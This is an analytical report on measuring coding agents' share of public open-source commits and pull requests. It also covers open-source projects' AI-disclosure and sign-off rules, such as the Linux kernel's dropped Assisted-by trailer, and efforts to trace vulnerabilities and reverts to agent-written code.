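Changing the repositories added about three percentage points and the extra markers added about half a point, regardless of which was changed first. RedMonk's preference for C and for projects with many contributors probably explains much of the three-point increase, since the package registries bring in more small, new and company-run repositories.

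The extra markers added only half a percentage point to the starting figure of 0.54%, but that nearly doubled the count in RedMonk's projects, from 94 to 182. In go-git, a library for working with Git, 269 of 731 commits over a full year had a marker, but only 12 of those matched RedMonk's rules. A study of go-git alone that used those rules would have missed almost all its declared AI use.

Broader searches need more checking, though. People also use "Assisted-by" to credit human helpers, and the raw matches included a trailer naming the programmer Daniel Stenberg. The list of repositories can be wrong too. One old JavaScript package still gives a GitHub address that now leads to an unrelated blockchain project, which would have added 3,135 commits and 273 AI markers to the count. The scan excluded it by checking GitHub's permanent identifier for each repository.

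RedMonk's argument that its figure can only be too low is nearly right, but false credits push a count upward. Visual Studio Code's false Copilot credits date from April 2026, within RedMonk's period. They seem to have had little effect on the August scan. Copilot's name appears 4,857 times in its results for the year to 29 July, and 4,613 commits have Copilot's own agent as their author. Even if the other 240 or so credits were all false, removing them would lower the year's marked share only from 2.93% to 2.89%.

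### A few repositories supply most of the markers

Although an average of 2.93% of commits had an agent's marker, most projects had no marked commits. Of the 3,533 repositories with any commits that year, 687 had at least one. Ten repositories supplied 40.8% of all the marked commits, and a hundred supplied 84.9%. RedMonk's much smaller sample was just as uneven, with two projects accounting for 73% of its marked commits and almost half the projects having none.

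The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what a few teams do. If the ten leading repositories had switched their markers off, the rate for the year would have dropped from 2.93% to about 1.7%. The scan covered 589,798 commits, but commits from one project tend to share the same tools, settings and rules, so counting more from the same projects wouldn't make the estimate much more reliable.

A single company can also make a whole programming community appear to use agents unusually often. In NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, the share of marked commits was 6.84%, the highest of the nine registries with at least 30,000 commits. Repositories run by Microsoft and its product teams supplied 95.6% of those marked commits, and autonomous agents made nearly all of them. Without these repositories, NuGet's share was 0.88%, the lowest of the nine.

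Some projects used an agent for only a short time. The Python tool isort had 49 commits by Copilot's agent in March and none afterward. One of Microsoft's Azure repositories had 275 in February and 28 in March. A sample from February alone would give a very different impression of these projects than one from April alone.

### Counting projects instead of commits

Robbes and colleagues' adoption rate is much higher than the commit shares because a project counts if it has even one trace of an agent. By 21 February 2026, 12.08% of their 128,018 projects had such a trace in their files. Of the rest, 11.5% had a marked commit, for a total of 22.2% of all projects. The high estimate is 28.66%.

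Younger projects adopted agents more often, but otherwise larger and more mature projects adopted them about as often as smaller ones. The same group had estimated adoption at 15 to 19% for October 2025.

The critical-package scan shows how much the unit of counting matters. About 19% of its active repositories had a marked commit during the year, but only 2.93% of its commits were marked. The share of repositories measures how widely agents have spread, and it counts a project that tried Claude Code once the same as one that uses it every day. The share of commits measures how much of the recorded work is marked as theirs.

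An adoption rate based on past traces also can't fall when people stop using agents. Measuring the share of active repositories with a marked commit each month avoids this problem. That share rose from 2.4% in August 2025 to 15.4% in July 2026.

Counting instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, gives a different figure again. In a separate check, the scan found them in 353 of the 5,682 critical repositories (6.2%). Of these, 228 also had a marked commit during the year. The file came first in 94, the marked commit came first in 98, and both appeared on the same day in 36. The date of an instruction file is therefore poor evidence of when a project began using agents.

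Rojas reports that new repositories with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. GitHub presents this as a correlation, since busy teams may be more likely to set up an agent.

### Estimates from words and from code

Abraham's project sorts pull request descriptions into eight groups by the words in them, without using markers or a preset list of words. Each description goes into exactly one group. Gruber reports that one group grew from 1.0% of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026, and reads this as a sign of how repetitive Claude's wording is.

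Nearly half of all descriptions moved into one style within 18 months, which is hard to explain without AI because people ordinarily pick up new expressions more slowly. Unlike a marker count, the estimate can also include agents whose markers someone removed.

Still, the grouping method doesn't identify an author. The fast-growing group may contain descriptions written by several models and by people who have begun to imitate them. Because the method assigns every description to a group, this one may also include some that fit it only loosely. Above all, the description and the code may have different authors. A developer can write a fix by hand and have Claude describe it, or replace an agent's description with a single line.

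Wayne used a simpler version of the same idea, tracking one word. More than 17,000 public pull requests had "spine" in the title between January and the start of September 2026, about 20 times as many as in all of 2025, while the total number of public pull requests grew only about 1.5-fold. The rise in "spine" didn't clearly coincide with the release of any one model. The rise is good evidence that something changed, but the word appears in only about one title in 6,500, so it can't show how many pull requests agents wrote.

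Anthropic may eventually have a better way to count the pull request descriptions Claude writes. According to Gruber, Anthropic says Claude will start using SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for prose. If the watermark covers these descriptions and developers leave them mostly unedited, anyone who can test for it could count them with a known false alarm rate.

Daniotti and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2024, AI had written about 30% of the Python functions that US developers committed to GitHub, compared with about 12% for developers in China. Their data end before coding agents became ordinary products, so the AI-written functions came mostly from completion tools and chatbots, which rarely leave markers. The 30% therefore can't be compared with later counts of agent commits, and the lower figures for 2026 don't show that AI use fell.

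### Correcting the count from an imperfect detector

An estimate based on a classifier has to allow for its mistakes. Suppose agents wrote a share *s* of the commits, and the detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. It flags a fraction *r* of the agents' commits and a fraction *f* of everyone else's, so the flagged share *q* is

*q* = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

Solving for *s* gives the true share:

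*s* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The most precise detector that Horikawa and colleagues ran on ordinary commits had a recall of 0.497 and a false-positive rate of about 6.27%, and it flagged about 8.83% of commits. The correction gives

*s* = (0.0883 − 0.0627) / (0.497 − 0.0627) ≈ 0.059,

or 5.9%, which matches the share of marked commits in the test. It has to match, because the researchers used the same markers to measure the error rates.

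In another set of repositories, a researcher would have the flagged share but not the error rates. The table shows what the same 8.83% would mean under different assumptions:

| False-positive rate | Recall 0.30 | Recall 0.497 | Recall 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 18.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| 6.27% | 10.8% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| 8% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

With recall fixed at 0.497, raising the false-positive rate from 4% to 8% cuts the estimate from 10.6% to 2.0%. At 9%, the estimate would be slightly negative, which is impossible and would show that the assumed error rates are wrong, but most wrong rates don't produce an impossible estimate. The false-positive rate could easily differ this much between projects, since the detector mainly reacts to long messages, and some projects require everyone to write them.

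Almost all the uncertainty comes from the error rates, so more data wouldn't solve this problem. With 2.7 million commits, random variation in the flagged share is only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

The 4% row would also apply if agents wrote 5% of the commits that Horikawa and colleagues counted as human, and the detector recognised them as often as it recognised marked ones. Some of its apparent false alarms would then be correct, and the real false-positive rate would be about 4%. The true agent share would be 10.6%, nearly twice the marked share. Nobody knows whether 5% is right for these commits, but Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI in the same share of AIDev's supposedly human pull requests.

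Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. Suppose AI wrote 20% of the functions in each of two countries, and a classifier has a recall of 0.8 in both. If its false-positive rate is 5% in the first country and 15% in the second, it flags 20% of functions in the first and 28% in the second. A researcher who assumed a 5% false-positive rate for both would estimate that AI wrote 20% of functions in the first and about 31% in the second, and would report a gap that doesn't exist. A classifier trained on little code from Chinese models could also miss more of the AI code written in China.

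The correction matters less when the flagged share is high. At the start of 2025, 1.0% of descriptions fell into Abraham's group, so at most about 1% of human-written descriptions could have been misclassified then. If the group caught 90% of AI-written descriptions in mid-2026, the corrected share would be about 49%. If enough people had also adopted the style to raise the false-positive rate to 10%, it would be about 44%. Under either assumption, AI writes a large share of pull request descriptions, but how much of the code it writes remains unknown.

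### Following agent use over time

A marker count can rise because agents do more work or because more of their work carries markers. Suppose agents write 20% of commits throughout a year and 15% of those carry markers, so 3% of all commits are marked. If a popular tool then turns its marker on by default and raises the share of agent commits with markers to 45%, marked commits triple to 9% of the total, even though agents still write 20%. RedMonk also distinguishes between new tools and new reporting, and concludes that both probably contributed to the growth but that its data can't separate them.

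In the critical-package scan, commits with a Claude Code trailer rose from 97 in December 2025 to 325 in January, 753 in February and 2,037 in March 2026, and the number of repositories with such commits rose from 39 to 190. Cursor's trailers rose only from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2. The scan's author thinks the cause was specific to Claude Code, because all three counts should have risen sharply if developers in general had become more willing to disclose AI use.

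Greater use is a better explanation than a changed default. A changed default would also affect only one tool, but Claude Code's trailer was already on by default in October 2025. Anthropic released two new models in February, which fits the timing. The data can't rule out that projects also became more willing to accept marked commits.

From March to July, the marked share in these repositories stayed between about 4.6% and 5.3%. Across GitHub, agent pull requests increased sixfold between March and September, and EconoTimes reports that activity picked up around June. GitHub mentions better models, more agent tools and more work in the cloud, but doesn't single out any one as the cause. The growth may have happened mostly in private repositories or new projects. Developers of critical packages may also have used agents more without leaving more markers. A researcher who had only the public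 commits could mistake the steady share for a pause in adoption.

Counting only one kind of marker, such as bot accounts, can hide a trend in agent use. Commits with an agent as author made up 0.40% of the total in August 2025 and 0.41% in July 2026, after peaking at 1.33% in between. Over the same period, commits that declared an agent's assistance rose from 0.08% to 4.92%.

Public counts now also depend heavily on one company's settings. Amplifying treats its figures for Copilot's agent, Devin and Jules as exact when they work through their own accounts. It treats its figures for Claude Code and Cursor as minimum estimates, because it can count their work only when it carries a marker. In one week of late October, Claude Code accounted for about three quarters of the marked pull requests that Amplifying tracked. If Anthropic turned the marker off by default and every user kept that setting,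 a marked share of 21% would fall to about 5%, even if developers kept using Claude Code as before.

This makes it hard to interpret the drop in Amplifying's own figure from 32.5% in late September to 21% five weeks later. Agent use may have fallen, a smaller proportion of agents' work may have carried a marker, or the sample may have changed. Amplifying keeps its exact search queries private, so outsiders can't check which happened.

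Public commits are most useful for tracking agents when researchers follow the same repositories with the same markers, report each tool separately, and note every known change in default settings. Even then, they show only declared use in public projects. Most pull requests now seem to be in companies' private repositories, which may have different rules, tools and kinds of work. GitHub could help by publishing its agent share separately for public and private repositories, along with the signals it uses to detect each agent.

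## What do projects ask contributors to disclose, and can they enforce it?

Counts of agents' work depend heavily on what developers disclose, and some projects have tried to require disclosure. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began asking for an "Assisted-by" trailer in early 2026. In October its senior developers agreed to drop the requirement, mainly because few contributors followed it. Kernel contributors still have to disclose AI use in other ways, and other projects' rules range from optional credit to a complete ban.

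### What the rules require

Most kernel contributors e-mail their changes to maintainers as patches instead of opening pull requests. A set of patches usually starts with a cover letter, an introductory message that stays in the mailing list's archive and normally doesn't enter the Git history.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool wrote a meaningful amount of a contribution, such as a new function from a chatbot, a file that a coding assistant drafted and a person cleaned up, or a commit message that a model wrote for a person's code. Contributors should disclose this in the cover letter and commit messages, for instance by naming the tools and the parts they affected. Spelling fixes, completion of names and boilerplate, renaming, and reformatting are exempt.

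If a few prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include them, but for a long session a summary is enough. kleptog (2026) makes a good case for summaries in *Preferred form of modification*, a comment on an article about Debian's AI policy. Raw model output is like a recording of someone answering a question, full of tangents and requests for clarification, and a written answer is more useful.

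The guidelines set no fixed penalty. Each maintainer may treat the contribution like any other, ask for extra testing, review it after human-written contributions, or reject it outright. Maintainers may also reject code without a detailed review if the contributor can't explain and defend it.

Fedora, a Linux distribution, has a narrower rule. Its *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* requires contributors to disclose AI use when a significant part of the contribution comes from a tool "without changes". They should disclose other uses where that might help, but needn't mention routine help with grammar. The Fedora Council added the duty to disclose after weeks of discussion, according to LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025). The words "without changes" leave a large gap. A contributor who renames two variables in a function written by Claude could argue that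 disclosure is only recommended.

Some projects refused model-written code before agents became common. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, banned it in April 2024. NetBSD, an operating system, began requiring written approval for it from its core team a month later, and QEMU, which emulates computers, started declining it in June 2025. These projects may have revised their rules since.

| Project and date of rule | AI-generated work | Disclosure |
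|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 2026 | Allowed, at each maintainer's discretion | Tools and affected parts, in the cover letter or commit message |
| Fedora, 2025 | Allowed | Required for significant unchanged output, for example in an "Assisted-by" trailer |
| Apache, 2023 | Allowed if licences permit | Recommended, in a "Generated-by" line in the commit message |
| ComfyUI, 2026 | Allowed | Agents' co-author trailers forbidden |
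| Debian, March 2026 | No decision | No decision |
| NetBSD, 2024 | Only with written approval | Part of asking for approval |
| Gentoo, 2024 | Refused | Not applicable |
| QEMU, 2025 | Refused | Not applicable |

Other projects have debated what their rules should cover. A May 2026 proposal to the Rust programming language project (Rust 2026) would restrict both how much contributors use language models and how much control the models have. Developers of LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, discussed a general rule against "extractive" contributions, roughly those that take more effort to review than they are worth to the project. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, one developer preferred to start from Fedora's text, arguing that a rule specifically about AI would be easier to agree on and apply.

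Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. The projects in the table are too few and too prominent to test this claim.

### Why only a person can sign off

The Developer Certificate of Origin is a short statement about the right to submit code, which kernel contributors make by adding "Signed-off-by" to a patch. They certify either that they wrote the change and may submit it under the project's licence, that they based it on work whose licence allows this, or that they received it from someone who certified the same. They also accept that the record of their contribution is public.

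According to the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents must not add the Signed-off-by trailer because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch has to review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing rules, sign off, and take full responsibility. The certificate is a claim about legal rights, and software can't own rights or be taken to court if the claim is false. Fedora's policy also makes the contributor responsible, by treating them as the author of the whole contribution, however much of it a model wrote.

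A sign-off puts a person's name on every patch, but it doesn't make the certificate true. If Claude writes a function for Dana, Dana usually can't tell whether the model reproduced part of somebody else's program. QEMU's developers concluded that contributors could not credibly certify such code while its legal status was unsettled. The kernel and Fedora let contributors judge the risk and accept responsibility for it. The projects disagree mainly about how much a contributor must know before signing.

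Git can't enforce the rule either, because an agent can type "Signed-off-by" too. The kernel's guidance is partly addressed to agents and tells them never to submit anything on their own. An agent will follow that instruction only if it reads the file or its user passes the instruction on.

### Author or assistant?

The kernel's debate began in June 2025, when the developer Sasha Levin described using a language model to write a kernel patch. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported that this surprised several developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. David Alan Gilbert then proposed a "Generated-by" trailer.

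"Co-authored-by" is practical because several agents already use it and GitHub recognises it. It is also a fair description when an agent writes nearly everything and calling the agent an assistant would reverse the roles. In a study of agents' pull requests cited by Horikawa and colleagues, people more often guided the agent or enforced the project's conventions than edited the code themselves.

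The objection to crediting a tool as a co-author is that an author is someone who can answer for the work. In *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, PeskyPotato (2026) favours keeping "Co-authored-by" for people and using "Assisted-by" for tools. The Linux kernel project had a further reason to avoid its own co-author trailer, "Co-developed-by": its rules require everyone named there to sign off.

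Neither wording shows how much the model did. In the kernel discussion, one participant asked which of these cases would require "Assisted-by: LLM":

- A model writes the whole patch from one prompt.
- A model writes the patch and a person carefully reviews every line.
- A person explores designs with a model, then writes the patch by hand.
- A model helps to find or reproduce a bug, and a person writes the fix.

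The first two clearly qualify, but they would get the same trailer even though the amount of human checking was very different. The third probably falls outside the kernel's guidelines, since a person wrote the content. In the fourth, the contributor should mention the tool because it helped find the bug.

### Should the trailer name the tool?

The original kernel format named both the agent and the model version, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for this on the mailing list. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, developers could find the commits the ruling might affect. If a model turned out to make a certain kind of security mistake, they could go back to its commits. Corbet would not guess whether either would ever prove useful.

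Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, objected that the project's history had become free advertising for AI companies. Theodore Ts'o added, in a message quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), that some developers use unreleased models whose names may not be public. By September, the Linux kernel guidance included Brauner's shorter form, "Assisted-by: LLM". The change ended the advertising, but the trailer can no longer be used to trace a flaw to a particular model.

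Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording the kind of help instead, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". In the thread that Corbet (2026) started with *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, he reported that agents were easy to teach this format. It is probably more useful to a reviewer than the model's name because it suggests which parts to check most carefully, but it doesn't help with either of the purposes that Corbet recalled.

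### In the commit, the cover letter or the documentation?

PeskyPotato wants disclosure in the commit, where tools can read it, and expects a note in a pull request to get lost. The argument is strong for anyone who later studies the project's history, because Git copies commit messages with the code but not pull request descriptions.

Others want disclosure somewhere less permanent. In the Fedora forum thread *Bad example?*, a participant reports that Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, forbids "Assisted-by" in commits because of the marketing and requires disclosure in the pull request. Replies to an early kernel proposal, *[RFC PATCH] docs*, argued that the cover letter was the right place to describe how someone made a patch. One suggested including a standard line there that people could search for in the mailing list's archive. This would keep much of a trailer's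 benefit, but researchers would have to match archived messages to commits.

In PHP Boy Scout's *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026), Matt Cockayne defends a third position: he credits AI in documentation but tells his coding agent to leave its name out of commits. He compares documentation to a film's credits and a commit to a signature on a contract, which shows who is answerable. When a user complained that his software listed a model as the author of reference pages, he listed the human authors first again and kept the model as an additional author.

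Cockayne is right that contributing and taking responsibility are different, but a commit can record both. "Signed-off-by: Dana Ruiz" and "Assisted-by: LLM" can appear on adjacent lines, and the second doesn't weaken the first. His practice makes it clear who is responsible, but it also makes his agents' code look human-written to anyone searching for markers.

### The case for asking at all

The main reason to require disclosure is to help reviewers decide how to spend their time. A model can produce a patch much faster than a maintainer can check it, so maintainers want to know which patches need closer review and which contributors to help. In July, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, opposed removing the AI-disclosure trailer because it was already useful for many patches he handled, but by October he supported removing it. When somebody half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by"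 trailer at the October meeting, the developer Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time on, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026).

Disclosure might also protect the project's licence. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel AI wrote, the project can't claim US copyright in it and so can't enforce its licence. The US Copyright Office does expect applicants who register a work to identify AI-generated parts. But the paper overstates the problem, because people wrote most of the kernel before language models could, and adding patches doesn't remove the copyright in that code. The trailer wouldn't have solved the problem anyway, since it never identified which lines a model wrote.

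Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks maintainers should care whether contributors understand their code, not which tools they use. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), he sarcastically proposed banning compilers in reply to Laurent Pinchart, who defended disclosure. Pinchart had argued for clear expectations about AI use, which is a much weaker demand than a ban.

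Torvalds still makes a good point that maintainers want to know whether a contributor understands the patch, and that AI use is only a rough clue to this. The clue gets weaker as AI use spreads among competent developers, including Torvalds himself. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) describes a series of ten patches for which Claude Code wrote the implementation, tests and first documentation under his direction. Reviewers found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events. An expert's understanding evidently doesn't replace review, although code the expert typed could have had the same bug.

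Disclosure also invites prejudice. PeskyPotato openly uses trailers to avoid projects that rely heavily on AI. On a mailing list for the Haskell programming language, Moritz (2026) pointed out that if a project regards AI-assisted work as less than fully acceptable even when the contributor meets every condition, its disclosure rule identifies contributions the project would prefer not to receive, as well as recording where code came from. Contributors who suspect this have a reason not to disclose their AI use.

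### How many contributors complied?

Under the kernel's old rule, quoted by Pinchart (2026), leaving out the trailer "may impede the acceptance of your work". Levin agreed to write the policy without committing to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

In July, Corbet counted the trailer on 706 commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linux Stans reports that in October, LWN counted it on 1,884 of 18,533 commits for version 7.3, about 10%. The share may have doubled because contributors used AI more, because more of them disclosed it, or both.

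The compliance rate depends on how many patches should have had the trailer, which nobody knows. The table assumes that every patch with the trailer involved a language model:

| True share of patches needing the trailer | Share of those that had it | Share of patches without it that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |
| 90% | 11% | 89% |

At the October meeting, the maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors use language models. The share of patches in which models write a meaningful part may be lower, so the last row may be too pessimistic. But for most contributors to have complied, fewer than about a fifth of patches must have needed the trailer, which seems unlikely. If half of patches needed it, the absence of a trailer would lower the estimated chance of AI involvement only from 50% to 44%.

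The count may also miss some contributors who disclosed their AI use. Corbet reported that at least one maintainer removed the trailers before applying patches, so those disclosures don't appear in the Git history.

According to Linux Stans, others left out the "Assisted-by" trailer either because they had never read the rule or because they feared a backlash. Corbet concluded that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. On 8 October the Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of about 30 kernel developers, chose to drop it. By early November the published guidance no longer mentioned the trailer. The September version had also told AI assistants to add the trailer themselves, so agents that follow the guidance will now stop. A fall in trailers after October will therefore be poor evidence that kernel developers are using less AI.

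### What happens to people who disclose, and to people who don't

There is little evidence on whether disclosing AI use makes a contribution less likely to be accepted, and no published study seems to have compared similar contributions with and without disclosure. Comparing merge rates for pull requests with and without disclosure would not be enough, because the two groups contain different kinds of work and some contributors use AI without disclosing it. A fair test would randomly add or omit the disclosure on equivalent patches, though maintainers might reasonably object to being deceived.

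Raskin and colleagues' study of slop pull requests also can't show how often maintainers accept disclosed work, because its sample contained only work they had already judged harshly.

Kernel developers disagree about whether disclosing AI use or concealing it hurts a contributor more. In an exchange that Stoakes (2026) continues, Vlastimil Babka argued that enforcement is impossible, because a contributor can deny using AI and even a patch with many signs of it provides no definite proof. On this view, the penalty falls on those who disclose. Pinchart replied that contributors are also penalized for concealment, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will demand more of someone they think deceived them.

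Both can be right about different people. Suppose that disclosing AI use delays a patch by a week, and that maintainers challenge one in twenty contributors who hide it. Hiding it saves time on average unless a challenge sets the contributor back more than 20 weeks. Losing the maintainers' trust might well set an established contributor back that far, but a newcomer with one patch has little trust to lose. This fits Brauner's observation that few people outside the core contributors bother to disclose. The rule therefore works best on established contributors, whom maintainers least need to check.

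Lorenzo Stoakes once told a contributor that they would have to earn trust again, after seeing what he considered overwhelming evidence of AI slop. Other developers disagreed, and the argument became long and draining. He expects that newcomers will eventually start with no trust and have to build it. Maintainers would then not need to prove AI use, but joining the project would also become harder for people who write every line themselves.

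Brauner (2026) proposed letting each part of the kernel set its own rule. Maintainers who value disclosure could then ask for it, but contributors would have more rules to learn, and not knowing the rule was already part of the problem.

### The open-tv dispute

A maintainer can prove little about how a contributor wrote the code. For example, the maintainer of the media player open-tv thought an 8,770-line pull request was AI-generated, but the contributor admitted only to using autocompletion.

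The maintainer could see how large the change was, which account submitted it and that its commits had no marker, and could run the code to check whether it worked, but none of this shows whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. More than 240 users supported the maintainer's comment, which shows that many people shared the suspicion, but not that any of them had better evidence. A detector wouldn't give a reliable answer either, since two out of three flags from the most precise one tested on ordinary commits were wrong.

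The two accounts may not fully contradict each other, because a change made with "only autocompletion" could still need disclosure in some projects. A developer who accepts hundreds of multi-line completions could honestly call the result autocompletion. The kernel's guidelines exempt completion of names, boilerplate and trivial patterns, but they would require disclosure of a tool that supplied whole functions this way.

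The contributor would also have trouble proving that they didn't use an agent. A session log can show agent use, but a lack of logs doesn't rule it out, because the contributor decides which records to hand over. Drafts and a history of small commits would make human work more plausible, though an agent can produce those too.

A maintainer can avoid the question by asking the contributor to explain the design, justify particular choices and fix a fault that a reviewer points out. This tests roughly what Torvalds wants to know, but it takes time, and in a written exchange the contributor can get the answers from a model. Other rules are easier to enforce. A project can require contributors to discuss large changes first, split them into reviewable parts and include tests. The maintainer can check all of this without knowing who wrote the code, and could reject an 8,770-line pull request for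 its size alone.

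## What does attribution add when an agent's contribution causes harm?

Suppose Omar merges Dana's pull request, most of which Claude Code wrote, and six months later someone discovers that the new login code lets attackers in without a password. The people affected will want to know which tool produced the faulty lines, who told it to, who approved the result, and who has to repair the damage. A trailer that names Claude addresses only the tool. Other records cover more, but none covers everything:

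| Record | Which tool wrote it? | Who directed the tool? | Who approved the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's trailer or footer | Yes, if accurate | No | No |
| Author and committer names | Only if the agent's name is there | Often, but anyone can type them | Sometimes, as committer |
| Agent's own account | Yes | Only if the commit also names a person | No |
| Platform's login records | Only for agents with their own accounts | Usually, as the account that opened the pull request | Yes, as the account that merged it |
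| Sign-off | No | Not necessarily | Names whoever vouched for the right to submit it |
| Session log or line-by-line record | Yes | Usually | No |

The table has no column for repair because none of these records shows who must do it. Most open-source licences disclaim liability, so any duty to compensate users depends on contracts and laws outside the repository. The project's maintainers usually have to fix the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and found that people made most of the later changes to agents' code under every counting method it used. People's true share may be lower because some agents' edits are unmarked.

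### Tracing a vulnerability to an agent's commit

Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to identify the tool behind flaws that are already public. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced, most of them with a CVE number, an identifier from the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The project's methodology page and code repository describe how it finds them:

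1. It collects advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities, and looks for the commit that fixed each one.
2. It uses Git's "blame" command to find the commits that last changed the affected lines. If one of these is a squash merge, it retrieves the original commits from GitHub.
3. It searches those commits for trailers, bot e-mail addresses and other markers from 40 AI tools.
4. A language model works out the cause of the flaw from the fix, then judges whether each marked commit introduced it.

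Retrieving the original commits makes the result much more precise, because it separates an agent's commits from a person's.

In its latest count, which covers May 2025 to 24 March 2026, the radar scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 CVEs to AI tools, 43 of them rated high or critical. It could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, or about 11,200, so the 78 CVEs are about 0.7% of the cases in which it could have found an agent.

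Finding the commit that introduced a flaw is difficult even when every commit has an accurate marker. Many security fixes add a missing check, and Git doesn't record who left it out. A tracing program then has to rely on neighbouring lines, which may have a different author. If Claude Code had only reindented login code that Omar wrote in 2019, `git blame` would attribute those lines to Claude's commit. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes automatic tracing as unreliable for this purpose, and notes that using an AI agent makes it more reliable but doesn't fully solve the problem.

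The radar's language model should catch some of these errors. It examines only commits that have a marker, though, so it can remove a wrong attribution but can't add a missing one.

### How missing markers bias the count

Hanqing Zhao, one of the radar's researchers, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count at that time, 74, was a lower bound, because the other 50,000 or so cases were not necessarily human-written. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. It had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but the researchers could confidently link only about 20 of the advisories to AI because someone had removed most of the traces of AI.

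Zhao estimated that the real total was 5 to 10 times the detected one, or 370 to 740. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from projects like OpenClaw, where agents seem to have written much of the code and left few markers. The multiplier could be much smaller in a project where people write most of the code, or where agents mark their work.

Missing markers also distort comparisons between tools. Suppose two agents each introduce 100 vulnerabilities, but one marks 90% of its commits and the other 10%. Even if the radar traced every vulnerability to the right commit, it would list 90 for the first agent and 10 for the second. Eight of the ten recent entries on the radar's front page name Claude Code, which signs its commits by default, and five of the ten are in OpenClaw. These entries show that Claude Code has introduced real flaws, but not that it introduces more per commit than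 other agents. *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset for studying vulnerabilities in AI-written C and C++ functions, also uses markers to find its samples, and its largest source is Claude Code, with 14,221 functions.

The monthly rise in vulnerabilities could come entirely from an increase in marked commits, with no change in the share that are faulty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the radar's count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, nearly a sixfold increase. Over the same months, the number of Claude Code trailers in the critical-package scan rose from 325 to 2,037, slightly more than sixfold. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ and a flaw disclosed in March may date from months earlier.

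The total number of advisories also rose. According to *Agents on the Patch Path*, GitHub published at most 422 reviewed advisories in any month of 2025, but between 1,366 and 1,704 each month from March to July 2026.

That study looked at the commits that advisories cite, which are usually fixes, and found 448 advisories with a commit that credited an agent. An agent's name beside a vulnerability may therefore mean that the agent fixed the flaw. The share of advisories with any trace of an agent, including a few with only a configuration file, rose from 1.0% in 2025 to between 6.4% and 9.9% in each month from July to September 2026.

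### Do agents' changes fail more often?

The radar doesn't count harmless marked commits, so it can't show whether agents' code is riskier than people's. Other studies compare how often projects revert, or undo, agents' and people's changes. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days. Khosravani and Mockus compared marked commits with human ones.

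| Agent | Unit | Agent's work reverted | Human work reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Pull request | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | Pull request | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | Pull request | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Copilot | Pull request | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Devin | Pull request | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Aider | Commit | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| Claude Code | Commit | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | Commit | 1.38% | 1.03% |

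Among the pull requests, only the figures for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain.

Claude Code's revert rate is almost ten times as high for pull requests as for commits, probably because the studies define a revert differently. Kraishan took the file that each pull request changed most and looked for later commits to it with revert-like messages. A commit that undid someone else's change to the same file could also count, which would raise the rate for files that change often.

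The low revert rate for Codex may also reflect the projects in the sample. All the human pull requests came from 810 repositories, which also contained 9,750 agent pull requests. The revert comparison included 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of them must have come from repositories with no human pull requests in the sample. Those projects may revert changes less often for reasons unrelated to Codex.

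People also choose which work to give an agent, as Kraishan acknowledges. If Dana asks Claude to fix typos but redesigns the login system herself, her changes will probably be reverted more often, even if Claude would have done worse on the redesign. The comparison also covers only merged changes, so an agent may look reliable because maintainers rejected its worst work.

Counting unmarked agent commits as human makes the difference between agents and people look smaller. Suppose projects revert 4% of agents' commits and 2% of people's, but agents wrote a third of the commits labelled human. The measured human rate would be about 2.7%, so agents' commits would appear 1.5 times as likely to be reverted as people's, instead of twice as likely.

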